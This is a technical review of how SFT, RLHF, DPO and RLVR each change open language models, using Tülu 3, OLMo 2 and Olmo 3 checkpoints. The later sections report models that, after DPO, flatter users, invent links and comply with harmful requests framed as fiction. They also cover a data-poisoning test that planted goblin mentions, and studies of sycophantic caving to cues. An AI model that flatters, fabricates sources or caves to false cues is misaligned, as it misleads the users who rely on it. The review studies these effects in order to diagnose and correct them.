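$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

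This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The length includes any training examples, added weights or prompts the program contains. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit.

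With models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, the team found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that achieved strong results on some tasks. For comparison, LIMA's training text would take up about 3 megabytes uncompressed, at four characters per token.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results support part of the hypothesis and qualify another part. Pretrained models could perform strongly, but reaching their best performance often took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-trained models reached the same level with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. So post-training has a large effect, even if it mostly makes existing abilities easier to use. Because the study compared only pretrained and post-trained checkpoints, it does not show how much of the reduction in program length came from SFT and how much from preference training.

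### Llama 3.1 and the same mistake in 2026

Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024 in base and Instruct versions. Both have the same architecture and pretraining, which avoids some of LIMA's problems, but comparing them still doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), citing Meta's own report, states that the company applied several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling (keeping the best of several sampled answers) and DPO, and that it considered reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO less stable and harder to scale. On this account, Llama 3.1 Instruct was not trained with RLHF in the strict sense.

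*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) nonetheless compares the two 8-billion-parameter versions "to isolate the RLHF effect". The base model used 0.49 em dashes per thousand words and the Instruct model used none, which Freeburg attributes to Meta's RLHF. At the requested length, the base model's ten essays would contain only about five em dashes in total, so the difference could be chance. Even if it is real, SFT on answers without em dashes could have caused it.

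Tam gets the method right but still attributes too much to one part of it. Tam studied political language in the same two models. Asked to continue "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", the base model wrote in the conservative think tank's voice, while the Instruct model described the organisation and listed its positions. Tam also measured the models' activations along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. Across 84 prompts, the scores had a range of 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the Instruct model.

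Tam attributes this difference to "preference-based alignment", but the Instruct model also went through SFT. Training on example answers written in a neutral, explanatory style could plausibly produce the same change in the text. Tam also acknowledges that the direction used to score activations came from a probe fitted to the Instruct model, so the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all.

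Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, handle the same contrast more carefully. They had the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions forecast simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then collapsed. Post-training increased the forecast error at least tenfold on 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. No series in a control set with linear growth showed such an increase, so the Instruct models weren't worse at forecasting in general. Merrill and colleagues attribute the effect to post-training as a whole and state that the contrast "bundles RLHF with broader post-training". Even that wording is imprecise by Tam's account, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it.

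### What a base and Instruct pair can show

Comparing an Instruct model with the base model it was trained from can reveal the net effect of the company's post-training on the prompts tested. It can also show that the model had a habit before post-training. For instance, the base model in Freeburg's study already used em dashes and markdown formatting, so Meta's post-training did not introduce either.

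Comparing a base model with its Instruct version cannot show which training stage caused a change. In Freeburg's case, SFT might have cut the rate of em dashes from 0.49 to zero and DPO had no effect, or SFT might have raised the rate to 5 and DPO then cut it to zero. The base and Instruct models would be the same either way. Finding no difference between base and Instruct also doesn't mean that no stage had an effect, since two stages may have cancelled each other out.

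Repeated rounds of training make the stages harder to separate, even in principle. After the first round of DPO, rejection sampling selects answers from a model already trained on preferences. SFT on those answers passes on some of the effects of DPO, much as FeedME may have passed on those of RLHF.

The base model may also be capable of a behaviour that researchers have seen only in the Instruct model, since a base model may answer quite differently when given a few worked examples. Before crediting post-training with a new ability, researchers therefore need to try several prompts on the base model and check how much the chat template alone changes the Instruct model's answers.

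## Behaviour after each training stage in summarisation and instruction following

Measuring a model after SFT and again after RLHF shows the effect of each stage more clearly than comparing finished assistants does. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) did this for summarisation and instruction following in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They concluded that RLHF models do better than SFT models on unfamiliar prompts but produce less varied text.

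### The models and the two tasks

The main experiments used LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta. For summarisation, the team fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and trained a reward model on about 64,000 human choices between two summaries. They then trained the SFT model with PPO, setting the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.05. They repeated the summarisation experiments on OPT, an older family of Meta base models, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

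The SFT and RLHF models for instruction following came from AlpacaFarm, a public research project on learning from human feedback. AlpacaFarm trained its SFT model on answers from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so the SFT model may have picked up some of the RLHF model's behaviour.

### Best-of-N as a control

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without reinforcement learning and leaves the SFT model's weights unchanged. The SFT model generates $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Kirk and colleagues set $N$ to 16 for the LLaMA models.

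If best-of-16 improves on SFT as much as RLHF does, the preferences captured by the reward model are enough to explain the gain. If an effect appears only after RLHF, it probably comes from the reinforcement learning, either because PPO changes the weights or because it optimises for reward more strongly than best-of-16 does.

That last possibility matters because the two methods can favour the reward model's preferred answer to very different degrees. In the earlier two-answer example, the SFT model gave the better answer, B, 20% of the time. Best-of-16 returns B unless all sixteen samples are A, so it returns B 97% of the time. The RLHF optimum with $\beta = 0.5$ gave B 65% of the time. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it would return B just as often if B scored only slightly higher than A.

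In other cases best-of-N is the weaker method, because drawing 16 samples can make an answer at most 16 times as likely. Answer C, which the model gave once in a million tries, would still appear at most 16 times in a million.

With many possible answers and no tied scores, an answer that outscores a fraction $u$ of the SFT model's answers becomes $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers gives the KL divergence from the SFT model:

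$$\text{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N = 16$, the KL divergence of best-of-$N$ from the SFT model is 1.84 nats. A PPO run may end with a smaller divergence or a much larger one, depending on the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ and the length of training. Comparing best-of-16 with PPO therefore holds the reward model fixed, but the amount of optimisation against it can differ.

### Performance on unfamiliar prompts

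GPT-4 compared each of the LLaMA models' answers with a reference answer. A model's score was the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 judged its answer better. The generalisation gap is the score on prompts like the training prompts minus the score on unfamiliar ones.

For summarisation, the unfamiliar texts were news articles. Best-of-16 scored highest on both Reddit posts and news, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three scored lower on news by about the same amount, so RLHF did not narrow the gap between Reddit and news. Since best-of-16 did best, improving on SFT did not require reinforcement learning.

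The unfamiliar test sets for instruction following were AlpacaEval, which collects prompts from several public datasets, and Sequential Instructions. The second is harder because each prompt contains several steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. RLHF scored highest on every set, followed by best-of-16 and then SFT. The gaps were similar on AlpacaEval, but RLHF's score fell much less than the others' on Sequential Instructions.

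Head-to-head comparisons between the models also showed a small difference on AlpacaEval. RLHF and best-of-16 each had a win rate against SFT about 3.5 percentage points higher there than on familiar prompts. Because both methods improved similarly, the reward model probably accounts for the gain. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why RLHF beat best-of-16 on this task but lost to it in summarisation.

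The results depend on how closely GPT-4's judgements match people's. On existing sets of human choices between summaries, GPT-4 agreed with the human label 71.7% of the time for Reddit posts and 65.5% for news, about as often as people agree with each other. In a smaller check on 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference in six cases (24%) and the SFT summary in only two (8%). Human labellers showed no such difference, preferring each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time, but the sample is too small to overturn the main result.

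### Diversity for one prompt and across prompts

To measure diversity, the team sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Let $y_{i,j}$ be answer $j$ to prompt $i$, and let $D$ be any measure of how varied a set of texts is. They computed

$$D_{\text{one prompt}} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D(y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,16}), \qquad D_{\text{across}} = D(y_{1,1}, y_{2,1}, \dots, y_{500,1})$$

A model that summarises each post differently, but repeats the same summary whenever it is given the same post, would have low diversity for a single prompt and high diversity across prompts.

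$D$ has three versions. The first counts distinct word sequences, relative to the number expected from random text of the same length. The second converts each answer to a vector that represents its meaning and takes one minus the average similarity between vectors. The third uses a classifier to find sentences that contradict or imply each other, and rises with the number of contradictions. The table gives the results for the largest OPT models.

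| Measure | SFT, one prompt | RLHF, one prompt | SFT, across | RLHF, across | Best-of-N, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Contradictions | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Sixteen identical summaries of one post would score about 1/16, or 0.06, on distinct word sequences. The RLHF model scored 0.07, so it wrote nearly the same summary each time. But its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's.

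This narrowing differs from the one janus described in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, where a model repeated the same stock phrases for quite different prompts. On LLaMA 7B, RLHF did slightly reduce diversity across prompts, and Kirk and colleagues present this as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF causes such a collapse. The OPT results weaken that claim, because RLHF lowered the difference in meaning between outputs for different prompts from 0.73 to 0.63 in the smallest model but had no such effect in the largest.

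On LLaMA, the best-of-16 control matched or exceeded SFT's diversity across prompts on the measures of wording and meaning, so the reward model alone doesn't explain RLHF's small loss of diversity. The study has no best-of-N results for repeated answers to one prompt, where RLHF's effect was largest. Getting them would have taken 256 samples per prompt instead of 16. Best-of-N might have narrowed those answers too, as it does in the two-answer example.

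### How firm is the trade-off?

Kirk and colleagues describe a tension between generalisation and diversity, which they suspect is partly inherent and partly a weakness of current methods. In summarisation, RLHF scored higher on unfamiliar text but gave less varied answers. However, the clearest evidence that RLHF narrows the generalisation gap comes from instruction following, where early tests found no meaningful difference in diversity.

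The team suggests that the diversity measures suit short texts and work poorly on longer answers. Another possibility is that the SFT model's answers already had fairly little variety, because it had been trained on a single RLHF model's answers.

Raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ reduced both performance and the diversity of outputs for a single prompt. If the trade-off between the two followed directly from the RLHF objective, a stronger penalty should eventually restore diversity, since with a large enough $\beta$ the optimum is the SFT model. The study doesn't explain why this didn't happen, but the result suggests that PPO did not get close to the optimum of its objective. Part of the lost diversity may therefore come from how PPO trains rather than from the preferences.

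The design also does not test what more SFT would have done. SFT made one pass over the summaries, with 116,722 training examples in the full dataset. PPO then ran for at least 250 rounds, each with four passes over 256 new summaries, for a total of at least 256,000 examples counting repeats. The SFT model used for comparison received no extra training to match PPO's and, as with InstructGPT, no extra human data.

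The team also did not examine the models' internals. For summarisation, they froze the first 80% of the layers during both SFT and PPO, so those layers have the same weights in the base, SFT and PPO models. Studying these checkpoints' representations could therefore provide little evidence about the effects of training the whole network.

### Variety in tokens and in whole answers

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes token-level diversity, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, from output-level diversity, which is how much its finished answers differ.

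A model can have low uncertainty per token and still produce varied outputs, or the reverse. Suppose it picks one of 16 story topics with equal probability in its first token, then generates the remaining 99 tokens with certainty. The choice of topic carries 4 bits, so the average uncertainty is only 0.04 bits per token, yet the model can produce 16 different stories. Another model might be uncertain about the wording of every sentence but always produce the same story in different words.

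O'Mahony and colleagues measured both kinds of diversity after each step of a controlled fine-tuning pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based training affected them differently. Which stage causes mode collapse therefore depends on the kind of diversity being measured. Later papers cite the study for different answers. *SED-SFT* (2026) cites it for a loss of diversity in SFT, while *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites it for a loss in the reward step.

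### Newer tests of SFT, DPO and RLVR

Kirk and colleagues did not measure the base models' diversity, so they could not tell how much SFT had already removed. Newer studies of open models include the base model, but they cover DPO and RLVR, not PPO on human preferences.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, tested OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. They sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts and fed each prompt's answers, one after another, to a separate base model. If the answers are similar, each one makes the next easier for the base model to predict. Their diversity score is the unpredictability that remains, multiplied by a measure of coherence so that random text doesn't count as diverse.

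The score fell after SFT, after DPO and again after RLVR. The fall after SFT is the hardest to interpret because the team used a chat template for the trained models but not for the base model. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that chat templates can themselves make answers less varied. This problem does not affect the comparisons between SFT, DPO and RLVR.

Karouzos and colleagues found a less regular pattern in Olmo 3 7B. They compared its reasoning version, Think, with its general assistant, Instruct, and with the RL-Zero models, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained after each stage, averaged over 15 tasks.

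| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | 93% |

In Think, nearly all the loss came during SFT, whereas in Instruct, DPO removed more than a third of what remained after SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data, because Think learned from the reasoning of only two teacher models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources.

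The comparison between Think and Instruct doesn't isolate the effect of the data, though, because Instruct's SFT began from Think's SFT checkpoint. From that checkpoint, SFT raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that SFT can make a model more or less varied, depending on the model and dataset. This is to be expected, because SFT copies the proportions in its data.

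The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning barely affects diversity, because these models also improved little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered between about 50% and 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On the same test, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's level. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training to maximise average reward tends to reduce diversity in this way even without a faulty reward.

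Reasoning tasks also provide evidence of losses during SFT. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang et al., 2025) found that during SFT, models became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it in at least one of several attempts. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse the decline.

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, which few users would miss, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable constraints, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a real narrowing of the answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remained.

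Stories have no correct answer to filter by. A language model judge rated the final Think and Instruct models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think's stories varied far more in wording than the base model's but less in meaning. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring wording alone would therefore suggest that post-training made the stories more diverse.

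## Open checkpoints from Tülu 3 and Olmo, and why matched pairs are rare

Karouzos and colleagues could measure Olmo 3 after every stage because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had published a checkpoint for each one. Ai2 also publishes the data and code behind its main language models, and many studies of post-training now rely on them. But none of Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 includes a matched pair, meaning two checkpoints that differ only in whether instruction tuning or RLHF produced them.

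### What Ai2 publishes

For Tülu 3, Ai2 post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and published a checkpoint after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 apply versions of the same recipe to base models that Ai2 pretrained itself, so their pretraining data are public too. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the chain of checkpoints for most of these models.

| Family | Billions of parameters | Stages after the base model |
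|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 8, 70, 405 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13, 32 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 Think | 7, 32 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 7, 32 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | 7 | Reinforcement learning only |

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the post-training stages of OLMo 2. Ai2 first ran SFT on the 7B and 13B models, using a dataset of 939,104 prompts adapted from Tülu 3's. For DPO, it used 366,700 prompts for the 7B model and 377,700 for the 13B, and collected answers from a pool of 20 models and from development versions of OLMo 2. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and Ai2 drew the rejected one from the rest. Finally, Ai2 ran RLVR with PPO, using at most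 100,000 sampled answers for the 7B model and 200,000 for the 13B.

Ai2 filtered the SFT dataset further for the 1B and 32B models, leaving 866,138 prompts. For both models, it also replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt and needs no value model. OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 32B therefore differ in data and algorithm as well as size.

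For Olmo 3, Ai2 published new post-training datasets called Dolci, with separate SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning sets for the Think and Instruct models. The Think sets also differ between the 7B and 32B models. Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning stage to code and general chat, including prompts without a verifiable answer, so the stage is no longer entirely RLVR.

Ai2 trained separate RL-Zero models on mathematics, code, precise instructions and a general mix, partly to rule out a problem in earlier research. Most of that research started from base models with secret training data, and if a base model has already seen the test questions, a meaningless reward can appear to work as well as a correct one. Ai2 removed overlaps between the RL-Zero prompts and the base model's training data, and outsiders can check this because both are public.

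Later releases have not added a stage that uses human preferences. In March 2026, Ai2 (2026) announced Olmo Hybrid with base, SFT and DPO checkpoints. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that share an architecture and a training recipe. The announcement covers checkpoints from throughout training, but no SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning stage. Olmicro may still be useful for comparing methods, since researchers can branch from any checkpoint and models of this size take little compute to train.

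Open data also lets outsiders rebuild the later stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) started from a pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B and repeated the rest of its training on Ai2's public datasets, through SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR. It used the same post-training settings for a treated model and a control. A comparison of SFT with RLHF could likewise change one stage and keep the others.

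### Why these stages are not SFT and RLHF

The step from SFT to DPO adds preferences, and reinforcement learning comes only in the next step, from DPO to RLVR, which adds no preferences. Comparing the SFT checkpoint with the final model covers both steps, but in OLMo 2 the preferences came from GPT-4o's ratings, not from people.

Ai2 had most of what it needed to train a version of OLMo 2 closer to RLHF. It trained reward models on the 7B and 13B preference data, but used them only to initialise PPO's value model. If the reward models had replaced the program that checked answers, the last stage would have been reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which differs from RLHF only in the source of the preferences.

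Comparing the base model with the SFT model doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning either, because OLMo 2's base models, like Olmo 3's, had already been trained on instruction data. About a sixth of the text in mid-training, the last part of base training, came from the instruction dataset FLAN. Ai2 made the 7B base model by averaging the weights from three mid-training runs. Each run included about 8 billion tokens from FLAN, more than a thousand times the size of InstructGPT's SFT dataset.

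The checkpoints show the effect of each stage in this recipe. The table gives OLMo 2's scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

| Measure | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 51.4, 55.9, 56.5 | 56.6, 62.0, 63.4 | 61.7, 68.8, 68.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 10.2, 27.9, 29.1 | 11.5, 38.3, 39.5 | 16.9, 44.1, 42.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.6, 82.6, 85.1 | 76.3, 82.3, 87.4 | 78.4, 85.7, 87.6 |
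| Safety | 94.6, 93.7, 93.3 | 94.3, 90.3, 89.7 | 93.8, 91.9, 85.9 |

DPO more than doubled the scores on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers used in training, so some of that gain may reflect preferences it shares with the AlpacaEval judge. RLVR raised the GSM8K scores, as expected from training on GSM8K's own training problems. Safety scores fell at every step.

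The smaller differences may be noise. Three SFT runs of the 7B model with the same listed settings averaged 49.59, 49.74 and 49.97, a spread of almost 0.4 points. RLVR raised the 7B average by 0.6 points. Ai2 also started RLVR from its highest-scoring DPO checkpoints, which makes DPO look slightly better than it would in a typical run.

At 13B, the last step consisted of three PPO runs. The first used a mixture of mathematics and instruction prompts. Its GSM8K score was lower than Ai2 expected, so Ai2 ran PPO again on GSM8K alone and then on MATH, a set of harder problems. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0.1, 0.03 and 0.1 in the three runs. The published difference between the DPO and final checkpoints therefore includes the effects of decisions that Ai2 made after looking at the scores.

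Researchers who study the models' internals have the same problem. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which probes OLMo 2 7B at each stage, describes its comparisons as observational rather than as tests of a training objective.

### Pairs that come closer

An early public pair was Vicuna and StableVicuna, two 13-billion-parameter models from 2023. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Stability AI then trained Vicuna with more instruction tuning and PPO, and released the result as StableVicuna. The extra instruction data is a confound because it could have caused differences between the two models even without PPO.

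Ye, Kim and colleagues observed in *FLASK* (2023) that nobody had studied models from different alignment techniques in sufficient detail. Their method scores answers on twelve skills, such as logical correctness, factuality and conciseness. Separate scores would help in comparing SFT with RLHF, since one overall preference score can hide a gain in readability and a loss in accuracy.

*Coopshift* (2026) gives an idea of what is available now. It compares seven model families that each have a public base, SFT and "aligned" checkpoint:

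| Last checkpoint used | Families |
|---|---|
| DPO | Olmo 3, Tülu 3, SmolLM2, Zephyr |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath |
| RLHF | InternLM2, Nemotron-Cascade |

InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade are the most promising candidates for comparing SFT with RLHF. The RLHF label doesn't show whether their developers used PPO or whether people supplied the preferences, so anyone comparing the SFT and RLHF checkpoints within each release would have to check both, along with any other changes between the checkpoints.

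OLMo 2 provides two public checkpoints at both 7B and 13B: a DPO model and the final Instruct model, which was trained from it using PPO with rewards based on checkable answers. Comparing them can show how PPO changes a model that has already had preference training, but not the effect of learning from human preferences.

Some researchers have trained pairs themselves. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied how RLVR changes a model's choice between ways of solving a problem. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B base models on 50,000 worked solutions from a stronger model, then applied RLVR to the resulting checkpoints. They also compared imitation and reinforcement learning by applying each separately to two other base models. They released their intermediate checkpoints, data and code, but they again rewarded correct answers.

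### Why there are so few

Matched pairs are rare partly because they are expensive. Ettinger and colleagues price computing time at $2 per GPU-hour. At that rate, trying four learning rates for SFT on the 32B Think model cost about $74,000, and continuing its best reinforcement learning run for another three weeks cost about $226,000. They had to run each post-training stage several times to find good settings, and they say the theory is least developed for reinforcement learning. A fair comparison needs this search for both methods, because otherwise the result favors the better-tuned one.

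Reinforcement learning doesn't always use the most compute, though. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a multilingual model from Gnani.AI with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any token. Its SFT took about 17,205 GPU-hours, and the reinforcement learning run for the released model took 763, less than 5% as much. Compute would not have stopped the team from training a second model for comparison, and they did train two reinforcement learning branches from the same SFT checkpoint.

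Human preferences are harder to collect on a small budget. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to 33,207 prompts. OLMo 2 7B's preference data covers eleven times as many, and having people compare answers to all of them would be a large project for an academic group. Using GPT-4o's ratings avoids that work, but then the study is about AI feedback rather than human feedback.

Many developers of open models therefore stop before reinforcement learning. Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Olmo Hybrid all end with DPO, which is quicker to run. For Olmo 3's 32B model, a full search over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours of running time with 64 GPUs per job, while the first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to technical failures.

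Secrecy also makes matched pairs rare. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), most successful post-trained models come with little information about their data, code or recipes. Saha and colleagues trained most of their checkpoints themselves because popular vendors don't release intermediate ones. Meta, for example, released only the base and final Instruct versions of Llama 3.1. Raj and colleagues describe their intermediate checkpoints in detail, but Gnani.AI released only one model from the study and kept the SFT model it was trained from private.

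Developers also have little reason to train in the order a comparison needs. They want a better model, so they return to earlier stages when something goes wrong. Gnani.AI's second branch went through three rounds, and Raj and colleagues tracked how well it extracted answers from passages in an Indian language. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Round | What trained the model | F1 |
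|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly checkable rewards | 50.4 |
| 2 | A judge model trained on preference pairs | 17.7 |
| 3 | Imitation of the first-round model's token probabilities | 47.1 |

The second round resembles RLHF more than the first does, and it cut the score by about two thirds. Imitation then restored most of the loss. Someone with only the first and last checkpoints would see a drop of about 3 points and could easily conclude that little had happened in between.

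### Comparing with the wrong parent

Researchers can compare the wrong two checkpoints even when every checkpoint is available. Raj and colleagues did this at first. To measure what reinforcement learning had changed, they subtracted an SFT checkpoint's scores from the released model's, but they used the checkpoint from the end of the second-to-last SFT pass. Reinforcement learning had started from a later checkpoint, which they had exported partway through the last pass.

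| Test | True parent | After reinforcement learning | True change | Change from wrong checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.21 | 86.68 | +9.47 | −0.78 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.92 | 74.38 | +1.46 | +40.00 |
| CrossSum-Indic (summarisation) | 7.00 | 12.81 | +5.81 | −10.87 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 88.66 | 88.54 | −0.12 | +2.26 |

Three of the four changes have the wrong sign, and the fourth is 27 times too large. If the reinforcement learning model scored the same in both comparisons, the wrong checkpoint must have scored about 34 on AIME 2025. The true parent scored almost 73. So further SFT had produced nearly all of the 40-point gain that seems to come from reinforcement learning when the wrong checkpoint is used as the baseline.

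On MMLU, the wrong baseline instead made reinforcement learning appear to have almost no effect. The same arithmetic puts the earlier SFT checkpoint at about 87.5, so the last pass of SFT lowered the score by around 10 points and reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss.

The team found the mistake in the recorded path of the model file. Comparing result files hadn't caught it because nearly all the baseline scores matched. Model names on a public repository can also be misleading. InternLM2 has two public 7B models that look like the SFT model's base. *Coopshift* uses InternLM2-Base because the SFT model's documentation lists it as the parent. The other model had additional pretraining.

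Even when a model is compared with the correct parent checkpoint, the cause of a gain can be misread. The Gnani.AI model scored 36 points higher on MATH than the corrected baseline, but the scorer mostly gave credit to final answers that the model had put in a box. The share of boxed answers rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy on those answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. Raj and colleagues attribute about 95% of the pooled gain to the extra boxes. They haven't regraded the unboxed answers, so the true improvement in mathematics could be larger or smaller than the remaining 5% suggests.

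### Tracing a behaviour to preference data

Public preference data also lets researchers keep the training method the same and change the data. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, did this with Ai2's datasets. Its *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a way to predict what DPO will teach a model before training. The researchers pass the preference pairs through a model and translate its activations into recognisable concepts. They then predict which concepts training will strengthen or weaken, and find the examples responsible.

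Goodfire mostly used Dolci, which has about 260,000 preference pairs, and tested models from Llama 3.1 8B up to 70B. It reports that its predictions of what the models would learn had an $R^2$ of 0.9, accounting for about 90% of the variation in the measured changes. Goodfire is building the method into a product, so independent replication would be especially useful.

The most serious finding was that DPO on Dolci improved general performance but made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this to preference pairs whose prompts present a harmful request as fiction. In one pair, the user asks for help finding a drug dealer in an invented world without ethics, and the preferred answer complies while the rejected one refuses. Before DPO, a model refused a request about illegally converting a handgun for a thriller. It complied after training on the original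 data and refused again after training on a corrected dataset.

The corrected run kept a similar gain in general performance. Because both runs used the same algorithm, the corrected run is good evidence that the data caused the loss of safety. The falling safety scores in OLMo 2 may likewise come from particular pairs that reward compliance, rather than from preference training in general. *Where do LLM values come from* found the same pattern in Olmo 3 7B Instruct, where both SFT stages made the model safer and DPO made it less safe.

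Goodfire could only partly reverse two other effects of DPO. DPO made models give more links in answers about sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented. It also led models to flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although a general test of flattery showed hardly any change. One cluster of examples taught models to write enthusiastic stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond, a behavior that test designers would be unlikely to anticipate.

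To check the method against a known answer, the researchers added mentions of goblins to some of the preferred responses. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on unrelated subjects. The method found those examples and removed the effect.

In its account of the work, Ai2 quotes Leon Bergen of Goodfire as saying that the team could change one component and measure the result against the official Olmo checkpoints. An outside group could not have done this with only a final model.

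Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* reports a similar result for OLMo 2 7B, which also learned in DPO to comply with certain harmful requests. A probe on the model's activations flagged the suspect preference pairs. Removing them and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%, while swapping the preferred and rejected answers instead cut it by 78%. The larger effect of swapping suggests that many pairs were labelled the wrong way round.

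It is less clear that this works for SFT. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers trained small adapters on Olmo 3 7B with 1% of its Think SFT data, then tried to remove unwanted behaviours by filtering the examples. Many of the behaviours came back even when the training data contained only code or only reasoning. The researchers' best guess is that SFT shifts the model into an assistant-like mode that brings these behaviours with it, so no small group of examples is responsible. Filtering had much more effect on refusal, the main exception.

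## Answer cues traced through the stages of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

Many researchers believe that RLHF makes models sycophantic, meaning they agree with users at the expense of the truth. They reason that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model fitted to people's choices scores agreement highly, and reinforcement learning then produces more of it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users so much that it became unreliable.

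Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) review the early evidence, which is mixed, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Sharma and colleagues (2023) supported the first step of the argument. They found that, in preference data from the AI company Anthropic, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues compared models after different amounts of RLHF, including none, and found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion. RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency.

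Later results were mixed. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of these tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. The same year, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models, and found that instruction tuning increased it.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied the same question using Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, for which Ai2 has published a checkpoint after each training stage. They also tried to find the parts of the network responsible.

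### Caving and susceptibility

Gupta and colleagues used two versions of each multiple-choice question. One version contains a cue, text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. The cue might be a user's remark ("I think the answer is B"), a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or a worked example of the same question with the wrong answer.

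They measured the cue's effect in two ways. The caving rate is the share of questions on which the model switches to the cued option, out of those it answers correctly without the cue. Susceptibility is the rise in the probability of the cued option $X$:

$$\Delta p_X = p(X \mid \text{with cue}) - p(X \mid \text{without cue})$$

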